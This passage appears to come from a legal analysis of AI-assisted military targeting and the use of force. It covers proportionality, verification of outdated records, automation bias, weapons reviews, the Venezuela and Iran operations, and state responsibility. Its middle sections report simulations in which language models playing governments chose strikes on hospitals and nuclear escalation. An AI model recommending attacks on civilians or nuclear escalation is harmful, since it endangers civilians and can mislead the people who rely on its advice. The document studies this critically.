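The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a military objective, if the expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule sets no numerical limit, but US forces have used numbers to decide who must approve a strike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites leaked documents and testimony that, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes expected to kill at least 30 civilians needed approval from the defense secretary or the president. A strike below that threshold could still be unlawful if it promised little military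 advantage.

Article 57 turns these principles into duties for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A staff officer who puts an AI recommendation in front of a commander therefore has them too. Planners and commanders must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm
- refrain from any attack likely to cause excessive civilian harm

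Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that they were wrong about the target or the likely harm. They must warn civilians when circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. An enemy that stores ammunition beside a clinic breaks its own obligations, but the attacker must still take these precautions.

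### Which rules bind the United States?

The United States has not ratified the Protocol, so the Protocol's rules bind it only where they are also customary law. Customary law consists of what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005) lists the rules that the ICRC found to be customary. They include distinction, the two tests for a military objective, proportionality and the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The list has no separate rule on doubt, the issue on which the American position has been most controversial.

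The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, its legal guidance for its own personnel, said in 2015 that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. It argued that such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and encourage defenders to mix military and civilian sites. After years of criticism, the Pentagon reversed this position in 2023. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" otherwise, according to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024). Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, called the presumption a legal duty in Articles of War's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), but noted that the Manual doesn't necessarily represent the views of the whole US government.

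William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, reviewed the changes to the Manual in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023). He believes that the Protocol's doubt rule for objects is now customary law, which would bind the United States regardless of the Manual. He also cites two other lawyers, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who criticize the new wording as stricter than the Protocol. The Manual's presumption applies from the start, whereas the Protocol's applies only when there is doubt, which Britain reads as substantial doubt.

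The Manual is looser than the Protocol in another respect, because it requires "feasible precautions" rather than all feasible precautions. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Richard Durbin, criticised the omission of "all" before the revision, but the Pentagon didn't add it. The difference could matter if a staff has time for three useful checks and does only one.

### A score of 92 percent and a six-year-old record

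Suppose that, during a war, an AI system recommends attacking a warehouse, which it labels "ammunition store, 92 percent". The label is based on a six-year-old record, and a satellite image from this morning shows trucks at the loading dock.

The commander needs to know what the 92 percent measures. It could be the chance that the image shows a warehouse, that this is the warehouse in the record, or that the building holds ammunition today. Only the last comes close to the legal question. The trucks don't establish that the building holds ammunition, since a food depot has trucks too.

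Suppose the score is the chance that this is the building in the record, that the record was right when someone wrote it, and that 3 percent of such buildings change use each year. The chance that the warehouse is still an ammunition store is then

$$0.92 \times 0.97^6 \approx 0.77$$

Even if the 92 percent were accurate, nearly one in four recommendations like this one would still be wrong. Better software could include the record's age in the score, but even a reliable estimate of what the building holds would leave other questions unanswered.

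| What the commander must settle | What the software might show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a military objective now? | A label, a score and an image | The building's use today |
| Would attacking it bring a definite advantage? | A priority ranking | Whether the enemy still depends on it |
| Would civilian harm be excessive? | An estimate of casualties | How much harm the advantage could justify |
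| Would another option endanger fewer civilians? | Units ranked by time, distance and fuel | The danger to civilians from each option |
| Has anything changed since approval? | An alert | Changes that no sensor recorded |

An outdated record can also keep a commander from having the doubt that would protect a building. If the record lists a school as a barracks and the software attaches a high score, the commander sees no reason to hesitate, and the Protocol's presumption may never apply. The Manual's version works better here because it doesn't depend on doubt. It requires the commander to assume the building is protected unless they can point to information that shows otherwise.

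A six-year-old label provides some information, but the Manual's examples of precautions suggest that a staff should do more if it has time. These precautions include reviewing the reliability of the information behind a target, checking the target against no-strike lists, gathering more information and re-examining previously approved targets "at reasonable intervals". For the warehouse, the staff could find out who last confirmed the record and whether a relief agency has since rented the building.

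When the target is a person, the Manual rules out attacks based on "mere speculation," such as attacking someone only because he is a man of military age. +972 reported that officers checked only that the people Lavender had marked were men. If so, they relied almost entirely on the software to identify targets.

### How sure is sure enough?

There is no rule on whether 77 percent is enough. Under the Manual, a commander needs an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective, and that belief must be reasonable. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the commander is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Michael Schmitt, another specialist quoted in Articles of War, says the test is whether the attacker is "confident enough in the circumstances".

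The same 77 percent can therefore lead to different decisions. The warehouse will still be there tomorrow, so a commander with a spare drone has little excuse for not looking again. A commander whose soldiers are taking fire from a building may have only seconds to decide, but the gunfire is much better evidence than an old record.

Under what lawyers call the reasonable-commander standard, whether a decision was lawful depends on what the commander knew or should have known at the time, not on how the attack turned out. A commander who checks carefully but is deceived by the enemy may therefore have acted lawfully even if civilians die. Attacking a warehouse without making an easy check may breach the duty to verify, even if the warehouse turns out to be full of ammunition.

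What a commander must verify depends largely on which information counts as available. Boothby argues that commanders must consider all relevant information that is *reasonably* available, a qualifier the Manual leaves out. An analyst's note about the school in Minab never reached commanders because it was in a separate tool. If "available" means only what appears on the commander's screen, a force could reduce its obligations by connecting its systems badly. Boothby's reading avoids this because a commander would also be answerable for a warning that the staff could easily have found.

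Boothby also argues that if a force knows that a bias leads to misidentified targets and knows how to reduce it, reducing it is part of taking feasible precautions. The Manual instead describes measures against cognitive bias, such as training and having a separate team challenge a decision, as precautions beyond what the law requires. Boothby's view seems right. Applied to automation bias, it would mean that a force can't give its officers a recommendation system and treat training in the system's typical errors as optional.

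Customary law also requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (March 2026) criticised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Those changes may weaken legal oversight, but they don't show how many lawyers reviewed any particular strike.

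### Does speed wear away verification?

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that AI can make verification harder even when the software works as designed. Faster systems leave less time for each decision, and larger target lists require more decisions. Officers also come to rely on a smooth interface that hides where its information came from, a reliance the two lawyers call "cognitive outsourcing". The officers still make the decisions, but they increasingly approve recommendations instead of examining the intelligence. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that some delays in older procedures were useful because they gave people time to have doubts and check them.

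Their main example is Minab. They cite a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who said in a Sky documentary that staff were supposed to revalidate developed targets every three to five years but left records unchecked for much longer. The analyst also said that the agency had fully developed only a small fraction of its hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and that its leaders considered this acceptable. This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, commanders had reason to distrust old records before any software used them.

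Woodcock and Dorsey accept that the neglect predates AI, but argue that AI turns outdated records into strikes faster and on a larger scale. That is plausible, but Minab is weak evidence for it because earlier, slower reviews had also missed the change.

Two of their figures go further than the evidence. They write that Grok generated 2,000 targets in Iran, but Stanley didn't say this in the sworn statement. They also describe an ambition to generate 1,000 targets an hour, but the Army's goal is 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Their legal argument doesn't depend on either number.

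The most worrying risk Woodcock and Dorsey raise is that speed could change the legal standard itself. If every headquarters approves targets within a minute, lawyers may come to see a minute as reasonable and a longer check as unfeasible. Woodcock and Dorsey cite no ruling in which this has happened. The law's wording offers some protection, because "feasible" refers to what a force could practicably do, not what most forces do.

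That wording also supports the best reply to them. When Algeria joined the Protocol, it declared that feasible precautions depend on the "information and means available at the time", according to the text published by WIPO, a UN agency. AI is one of those means, so a force whose software can compare a thousand old records with new images overnight can hardly call the comparison impracticable. AI could then raise the legal standard as well as help staffs meet it. According to Drinkall, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said in 2023 that AI could improve the quality and accuracy of commanders' decisions as well as their speed.

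Whether it does so depends on how many targets the force takes on. Suppose ten analysts can each make four checks an hour, and 20 targets arrive in that time. Each target gets two checks. If AI doubles the analysts' speed but also raises the number of targets to 80, each target gets only one:

$$\frac{10 \times 4}{20} = 2, \qquad \frac{10 \times 8}{80} = 1$$

The analysts are now twice as productive, and each target gets half the scrutiny.

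The hardest legal question is whether a force can justify checking less because of its own pace. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* acknowledges that states disagree about which precautions are feasible and that the urgency of destroying a target can matter. According to the U.S. Department of War, the law doesn't stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance". Checking less to save time is easiest to defend when the enemy creates the urgency, for example by preparing to fire a missile. It is much harder to defend when a headquarters has decided to strike 500 fixed sites today instead of 250, because it could have made time for the checks by striking fewer.

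### Do weapons reviews cover software that only advises?

Some problems with a recommendation system are easier to find before a war than during one. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The ICRC (2026) position paper on autonomous weapons treats them as weapons under IHL, so Article 36 covers them. It is less clear whether decision-support software is a means or method of warfare, because the Protocol doesn't define those terms.

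The case against coverage is that advice harms nobody until a person acts on it, and Article 57 already regulates that person's decision. Coverage would also be hard to limit. If a program that ranks targets is a means of warfare, a weather forecast or a spreadsheet might be one too.

One argument for requiring legal review of AI advice tools is that the wording states agreed to covers more than weapons. A force that attacks from a machine-generated list arguably uses a different method of warfare from one whose analysts build every target file. The human decision is also a weak safeguard if officers approve recommendations in seconds. In a 2025 submission to the UN, the ICRC described legal reviews as a key way to ensure compliance with IHL as AI becomes part of military decision-making. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks states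 to develop common practices for legal reviews of military AI, along with testing, audits and reviews after operations.

The argument for requiring a review is strongest for software that proposes or ranks targets and weakest for a tool that summarises flight delays. A useful review of a targeting system would also have to set conditions for its use. Reviewers might approve the system only for records that someone has confirmed within the past year, or only if officers can see the source behind each label. They would have to repeat the review if the language model changed.

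The United States may have no international obligation to carry out such a review. The customary rules on weapons that Henckaerts lists don't include a duty to review new ones. But the Pentagon has long reviewed weapons under its own policy and could choose to include targeting software.

The ICRC is less prescriptive about advisory systems than about autonomous weapons, for which it wants new binding rules with clear prohibitions. Its submission to the UN made 16 preliminary recommendations for developing and using AI decision support, according to the ICRC's *AI in Military Decision Making*. Depending on the use, it would accept new legal instruments, operational guidance or policy measures. In an explanation of its concerns, the ICRC says AI should support human decisions and not "impair or replace" them. It also warns there that AI could increase the pace and scale of war, and that an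 enemy could deceive a system by tampering with its data.

In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026), writing for the campaign group Article 36, want states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. A halt would prevent some wrong recommendations, but it could also take away useful warnings if states applied it to all AI in targeting. A program that flags a possible school needs less proof than one that recommends an attack, because a false alarm wastes time, whereas a wrong recommendation can kill people. States could therefore stop using AI to recommend targets but still use it for warnings.

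### Models that chose hospitals

Reviewers would also need ways to test how a language model behaves when it can choose targets. In a test published in October 2025, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute put three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, in a simulated air war between six unnamed countries. In each run, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions a turn from a menu of 30. Of these actions, 15 were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as a bridge or a power plant, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

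Each model played 30 runs, ten each in scenarios set in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and the South China Sea.

| Model | Civilian strikes per run | Runs with a civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about 2 in 3 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about 1 in 3 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about 1 in 6 | 14.8 |

A language model can't violate IHL, because only people have duties under it. But a commander who knowingly ordered a strike on a working hospital full of patients would violate the principle of distinction, so a model that proposes one is giving dangerous advice. Civilian strikes were a small share of all actions. Six countries with three actions in each of 14 turns could take 252 actions per run, so civilian strikes made up about 1.4 percent of LLaMA-3.1's actions if it used all 252. LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini 2.5 had a statistically significant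 difference in the number of civilian strikes, but GPT-4o's figure was too uncertain to distinguish it from either. The region made no clear difference to the number.

Drinkall also gave every civilian and dual-use target an expected death toll, based on three real attacks of each kind. The values range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models tended to choose more harmful targets as the war went on. The average alone can mislead because it doesn't reflect the number of strikes. A model that hits one hospital and no other civilian or dual-use target would average 210 expected deaths, while one that hits ten hospitals and 90 bridges would average only 25.5.

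Drinkall acknowledges that the set-up may have encouraged violence, because half of the available actions were strikes. The test had no human comparison group and didn't measure how much the results depended on the wording of the prompts. The models also played governments at war, which is a different job from advising an officer who has to follow the law. Newer models have since replaced all three models tested, so the scores don't show how current models would behave.

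The test also measures a different failure from the one in Minab. The menu labelled the hospital as a hospital, and some models chose it anyway. A model that never chose a labelled hospital could still recommend one as a target if an old record listed it as a barracks. Researchers could test for this by giving a model a file with an outdated label and a recent image that contradicts it, then checking whether the model points out the conflict before recommending anything.

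## Does AI change when a state may lawfully use force?

A war can be unlawful to start even if the armed force fighting it checks every target properly. *Jus ad bellum*, the law on when a state may use force, comes mainly from the Charter of the United Nations and customary law. Its rules don't mention AI, but they cover any force that AI helps to plan. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, notes that the International Court of Justice has held that these rules apply "regardless of the weapons employed".

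### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. The Charter allows two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force under Article 42, and a state may defend itself or another state under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". A state that acts in self-defence must report to the Council immediately, and it bears the burden of justifying what it did, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

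In 1986, the International Court of Justice defined an armed attack as a use of force that is serious in its scale and effects. A single shot across a border probably doesn't qualify. The United States, however, treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack.

Customary law adds two limits. Necessity means that a state may use force only if peaceful means would not work. Proportionality means that it may use no more force than it needs to defeat the attack and the threat behind it. This proportionality rule applies to the whole response, unlike the IHL rule of the same name, which applies to each attack.

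Timing causes the most disagreement. A state may fight back while an attack is under way. Once the attack is over, a response is an unlawful reprisal unless the attack was part of a campaign and more attacks are likely. Several scholars also accept force against an attack that has not begun but is imminent. Roscini finds no basis in the UN Charter or in state practice for force against an attack that is merely possible.

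The dispute over imminence goes back to 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat that had been supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) describes a looser view, under which a state may act in the "last feasible window of opportunity" to stop an attack. Supporters of this view apply it particularly to cyber operations and weapons of mass destruction.

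In 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's preventive strike on an Iraqi nuclear facility at Osirak. The United States joined the condemnation and said that another state's capacity to do harm was not enough to justify force, according to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*.

### Why a good plan can be unlawful

Suppose the flood in the earlier example began when a neighbouring country opened a dam to save its own farmland. The flooded country's military staff uses AI to plan a raid across the border. Its soldiers seize the dam's control room in an hour, harm nobody and close the gates. Every step complies with IHL, but the raid still breaks Article 2(4) unless opening the dam counts as an armed attack, which is doubtful.

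The neighbour may then have a right to use force to recover its dam. If it shells the other country's villages to do so, it violates IHL even though it is defending itself. Whether a state may use force and how it may fight are separate legal questions because each side in a war usually claims to be the defender. If IHL protected only the people on the lawful side, each government would deny protection to the other's soldiers and civilians.

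Planning tools and benchmarks mostly deal with whether a plan would work. A perfect brief on Gulf Guardian, the benchmark scenario in which US forces protect civilians in Cuba, wouldn't show that the United States had the right to send those forces. A planning staff can list the legal basis as an assumption, but the government has to establish it.

### A 70 percent chance of attack

In a hypothetical case, a government uses a language model to analyse satellite reports, intercepted messages and news about a hostile neighbour. The model estimates a 70 percent chance that the neighbour will invade within five days. The defence minister asks whether the government may strike first.

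The estimate could support part of a claim of self-defence because it covers how likely an attack is and how soon it would come. It would be more useful if it came with its evidence, for example that the neighbour has moved ammunition forward and cleared its military hospitals. Deeks and colleagues warn that a bare figure encourages automation bias, and they want such systems to show the images and past behaviour on which the figure is based. People can then check the evidence and add information the system lacked. In a legal argument, the ammunition movements and cleared hospitals would probably carry more weight than the figure.

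No rule sets the probability at which an attack becomes imminent. On Roscini's strict reading, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. A 70 percent chance of attack fails that test because there is a 30 percent chance that no attack will come. If the figure is accurate, a government that strikes on ten such warnings will start about three wars with neighbours that weren't going to attack. Under the looser view, 70 percent might be enough, but the government would still have to show that this week was its last real chance to stop the invasion.

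It would also be very hard to find out whether 70 percent means 70 percent. Suppose the model gave that figure in ten earlier crises and attacks followed in seven. This looks perfect, but a sample of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. To measure the rate to within 5 percentage points, a tester would need roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.05^2} \approx 323$$

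such warnings, each from a separate crisis. A weather service can collect that many forecasts in a few years. Armed attacks are much rarer, and Deeks and colleagues point out that they differ so much that one may reveal little about the next. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) makes a similar point about military AI in general, which needs many opportunities for training when wars are rare and unpredictable.

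The evidence can also look the same whether or not an attack is coming. A government may move troops to the border only to frighten its neighbour into a concession, as Iraq did near Kuwait in the 1990s. Deeks and colleagues describe how a third country could plant false messages to provoke a war between two others. A model that reads thousands of messages may be better than a person at spotting an odd one, but reading more messages also gives a forger more opportunities to plant false ones.

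Necessity raises a different question, because the 70 percent estimate assumes that the government does nothing. Suppose the minister asks the model about other options and gets these invented answers:

| What the government does | Estimated chance of invasion within five days |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Publishes the satellite images and calls a Security Council meeting | 40% |
| Also moves air defences to the border | 25% |
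| Also opens talks through a mediator | 10% |

If these figures are right, a first strike isn't necessary, even though the original warning was correct. They are even harder to test than the first figure, because they depend on how a few leaders would react to steps nobody has taken yet. For example, the neighbour might see the air defences as preparation for an attack and invade sooner.

Roscini thinks AI may help to identify a coming attack but that necessity and proportionality depend too much on context to translate into computer code. That objection applies better to the systems Deeks and colleagues had in mind in 2018 than to language models, which can discuss necessity without anyone turning it into code. But a fluent discussion of necessity isn't evidence that talks would fail. A system's answer may also depend on the state's own view of the law. Deeks and colleagues expect a state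 that is more willing to use force to train its system on examples that reflect its preferences, and a prompt could have the same effect on a language model.

The 70 percent figure also doesn't show how large the attack would be, so it can't establish what response would be proportionate. The government would also have to defend its decision to the Security Council, and Deeks and colleagues write that nobody there would accept "We went to war because the computer told us to" as a justification.

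In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) argue that such cases deserve as much attention as AI on the battlefield. AI already indirectly affects decisions to go to war, through intelligence analysis. They consider more direct use inevitable, though they acknowledge this is speculative. They worry that leaders will defer to a machine's estimate, that a state won't be able to explain its decision, and that adversaries who expect human caution will misread a state that relies on AI. Other contributors to their project also see benefits, such as advice unaffected by a commander's exhaustion.

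One of their examples shows how a government could misuse an estimate without trusting it too much. The US intelligence community has 18 organisations, which may each develop their own AI systems, so a president could receive a 70 percent estimate from one and a 30 percent estimate from another. A leader who already wanted a war could cite the higher figure and ignore the other. Keeping a record of every estimate would make this harder to hide.

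### Does cheaper planning make war likelier?

Erskine and Miller report that in 2024, 61 states supported a non-binding document on military AI that listed a "lowering threshold of conflict" among its risks. The basic argument is that leaders weigh what an operation might achieve against the likely loss of lives, money and time. If AI reduces that loss, or only appears to, some operations that weren't worth it before will now seem worth it.

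Faster planning could also let a government attack before talks have finished. If a mediator needs 20 days to settle a dispute and a military staff needs 30 to plan an attack, the talks will end before the plan is ready. If AI cuts planning to three days, the government can attack while the mediator is still working. A quick success may encourage a larger operation. The Just Security article argues that the raid on Caracas in January led President Trump to hope for an equally short war in Iran.

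There are good objections to the idea that faster, cheaper planning makes war more likely. Planning is a small part of the cost of a war. If it accounts for 1 percent, making it free cuts the total by only 1 percent. Armed forces also start preparing years in advance for the wars they expect, and a government with a finished plan can still wait for mediation. The defender can plan faster too, which may make attacking less attractive, and better analysis might persuade a leader that an operation would fail. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists speed, accidents and machine miscalculation among the possible dangers, but notes that the effect of AI may change as people gain experience with it.

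The argument that AI planning tools make states more likely to use force is most convincing for small, quick operations that nobody planned in advance, because planning is a larger share of the effort they require and leaders expect few losses. Nobody appears to have measured whether states with AI planning tools use force more often than similar states without them. The United States began two major operations in the first two months of 2026, which fits the argument, but it also went to war often before such tools existed.

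### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have more evidence on the related question of whether language models themselves tend to choose force. In one of the early tests, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the decision-makers of rival countries (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). All five escalated early on. Peaceful actions were still more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). That paper also reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

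Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario. The human comparison makes this study more informative than most tests of escalation. But newer models have replaced all the models tested in both 2024 studies, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

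Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, including three in which a model faced a copy of itself. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and the models saw them described without numbers or ranks.

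The table shows how often each model crossed three thresholds.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from very few games. They are consistent with each model appearing 14 times, counting both sides when a model played itself, so 7 percent would be one appearance and 14 percent would be two. Any action above a threshold also counts as crossing it, so the first column may include games in which a model threatened a strategic strike without using a weapon.

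GPT-5.2's two full nuclear wars were partly accidents, while Gemini's one nuclear war was deliberate. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent mistakes and technical failures, and disclosed this only to that model. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other before the simulation escalated both choices to full nuclear war.

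GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of games and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, it crossed that threshold in every game and won 75 percent of them. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

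The result matters for the invented case because "within five days" is a deadline. A model that recommends patience when asked about a hostile neighbour might recommend a strike when told the neighbour will invade by Friday. Military staff could check for this by asking the same question with and without the deadline.

The models' forecasts also failed at critical moments, although they were fairly accurate in games without a deadline. In one game with a deadline, Claude had a large lead on the eleventh of 12 turns, and its reasoning took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a possible sign of weak resolve. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. An estimate that an attack is imminent depends on the same kind of forecast, about an opponent who may be about to change its behaviour.

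No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when it was losing. Necessity requires a state to seriously consider peaceful alternatives, though not to surrender. A model that never suggests concessions might leave out some of those alternatives. Threats weren't a reliable substitute for concessions, since opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions.

The set-up probably made the models more warlike than they would be as advisers. Each game had a winner, and the instructions gave one side a leader who tolerated risk. Some scenarios also included a warning that the models could lose allies if they backed down. No people played the same games, so the test can't show whether human players would have been more restrained. All three models also have successors. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) extends this kind of testing to the spread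 of nuclear weapons and arms control, where success may mean agreeing to a limit.

### The legal arguments over Venezuela

When US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the US government described the operation as law enforcement with military support. Ten days later, the Justice Department released a redacted legal memo, which concluded that the operation would not be a war in the constitutional sense. That conclusion matters for whether the president needs Congress's approval, but it doesn't settle whether the operation complied with the UN Charter. The memo also accepted that the operation would "constitute an armed conflict under international law", according to the Church of the Brethren's *Legal Issues Raised by Jan 3 Venezuela Action*.

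Commentators disagree about whether the memo defends the operation under international law. *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026) describes it as arguing that the operation was consistent with domestic and international law. *Trump OLC’s Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* (Lee) criticises it for avoiding the international question. The memo warned that the president's authority to order the operation wouldn't make all the force used in it lawful, according to WTOP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026).

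Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) calls the operation a clear and significant violation of Venezuela's sovereignty and the UN Charter. The Security Council hadn't authorized it, and the United States presented no evidence that Venezuela was attacking or about to attack, according to the University of Navarra's *States as protectors and violators of human rights*. Kontorovich (2026), in *Was Trump's Maduro Operation Illegal?*, defends the operation by arguing that force doesn't violate a state's sovereignty if its government consents. Maduro hadn't consented, so that argument depends on who counted as Venezuela's government. Kontorovich acknowledges that most scholars take the opposite view.

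Claude reportedly played some part in the operation, but using a language model for planning doesn't affect any of these arguments. Whether the force was lawful still depends on whether there was consent, an armed attack or Security Council authorization.

### The legal arguments over Iran

The United States gave a fuller legal defence of its war against Iran in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), addressed to the Security Council. It invoked Article 51 in defence of both itself and Israel, called the campaign the latest stage of an armed conflict already under way, and claimed that it had exhausted peaceful measures. Israel also invoked Article 51, according to Meletis's *The attack on Iran at the UN* (2026).

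In April the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) set out the argument in detail. It cites attacks by Iran and groups it supports over several decades, and holds that the resulting conflict had continued since at least June 2025. On this view, the United States didn't need a new justification in February and didn't have to reassess necessity and proportionality, though the statement maintains that the campaign would meet both tests. It also says the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence".

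The Just Security article argues that the statement confuses IHL with the law on when states may use force. The capture of a single soldier can be enough for an armed conflict to exist and IHL to apply, but the existence of a conflict doesn't show that either side had the right to start or resume the fighting. The article notes that the statement identifies no Iranian attack on the United States or Israel after June 2025, when Trump declared that month's war officially over. It also disputes that diplomacy had failed, because Omani mediators had said shortly before the attack that talks would continue the following week.

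The critics have the stronger argument on the usual reading of Article 51. If the earlier conflict had ended, the United States could lawfully use force only in response to a new armed attack or at least an imminent one, and it didn't claim in its own statement that an attack was imminent. Even if the conflict had continued, the use of force in February had to be necessary. The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026) reports that many legal experts consider the attacks unjustified under the Charter.

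The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *The Legality of the Joint Kinetic Operation* (2026) makes a different case for the war. It argues that two years of smaller attacks by Iran's forces and their allies added up to one continuing armed attack, and that a threat becomes imminent when the technical chance to prevent a catastrophe is about to disappear. It cites Roscini's article on AI for the second point, although Roscini's test is much stricter.

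Neither the US letter nor the State Department's statement mentions AI, and the speed of the campaign has no bearing on whether Iran had attacked first. AI could matter to such a case only as a source of evidence. It might help to show that Iran had directed an attack by an allied group, or to estimate how soon Iran could build a nuclear weapon. That estimate would fit the institute's argument about a closing window, but it would show only what Iran could do, which the United States said in 1981 was not enough to justify force.

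## Who is responsible when AI-assisted force is unlawful?

Suppose the warehouse in the earlier example is now a relief agency's food store. An ally's AI system produced the old record that lists it as an ammunition store. One company's language model summarised the record without its date, and another company's platform put the warehouse near the top of a target list. A commander approved the strike within a minute, although a drone was available to check the warehouse again, and the strike killed 12 aid workers.

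Software has no duties under international law, so only the states, people and companies involved can be responsible. The legal tests for each differ, so a state can be responsible for an attack even if no court could convict anyone for it.

### The state whose forces attacked

The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts treat much of their content as customary law, though the articles aren't a treaty. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Armed forces are part of the state, so a commander's decision counts as the state's own act, even if it goes against orders. A contractor's conduct counts too if the contractor acts on the state's instructions or under its control.

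A state can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. A claimant would have to show that the staff failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, but not that anyone wanted to kill civilians. If the staff took every feasible precaution, the state may owe nothing. Human Rights Watch's *Iran: US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) applies this test to the school attack in Minab, arguing that the use of outdated intelligence broke the laws of war and wasn't a "blameless mistake".

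A responsible state must stop the violation and make full reparation. It must restore what it can, pay compensation for the rest and, where that isn't enough, acknowledge the breach or apologise. It usually owes reparation to the injured state, so victims' families depend on their own government to claim the money and pass it on.

States can also pay compensation without accepting responsibility. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to law professor Rebecca Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the ship's combat system had labelled the plane a fighter jet, and the crew trusted the label despite contradictory data. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

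States must also investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces and prosecute them where appropriate. Marta Bo warns in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that AI may make this harder because investigators can't easily trace how a system reached its recommendation. In the warehouse case, investigators would need the record as it stood that morning, the model's version and summary, and a log of what the commander opened and for how long. Rerunning the prompt months later wouldn't replace these, because the supplier may have changed the model, and even the same model can give a different answer. Bo suggests better decision logs, including blockchain-based ones, which make later tampering easier to detect.

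### The ally that shared the record

Under Article 16 of the Commission's articles, a state that helps another state commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. The Commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the act. Lawyers disagree about this requirement because the article itself mentions only knowledge.

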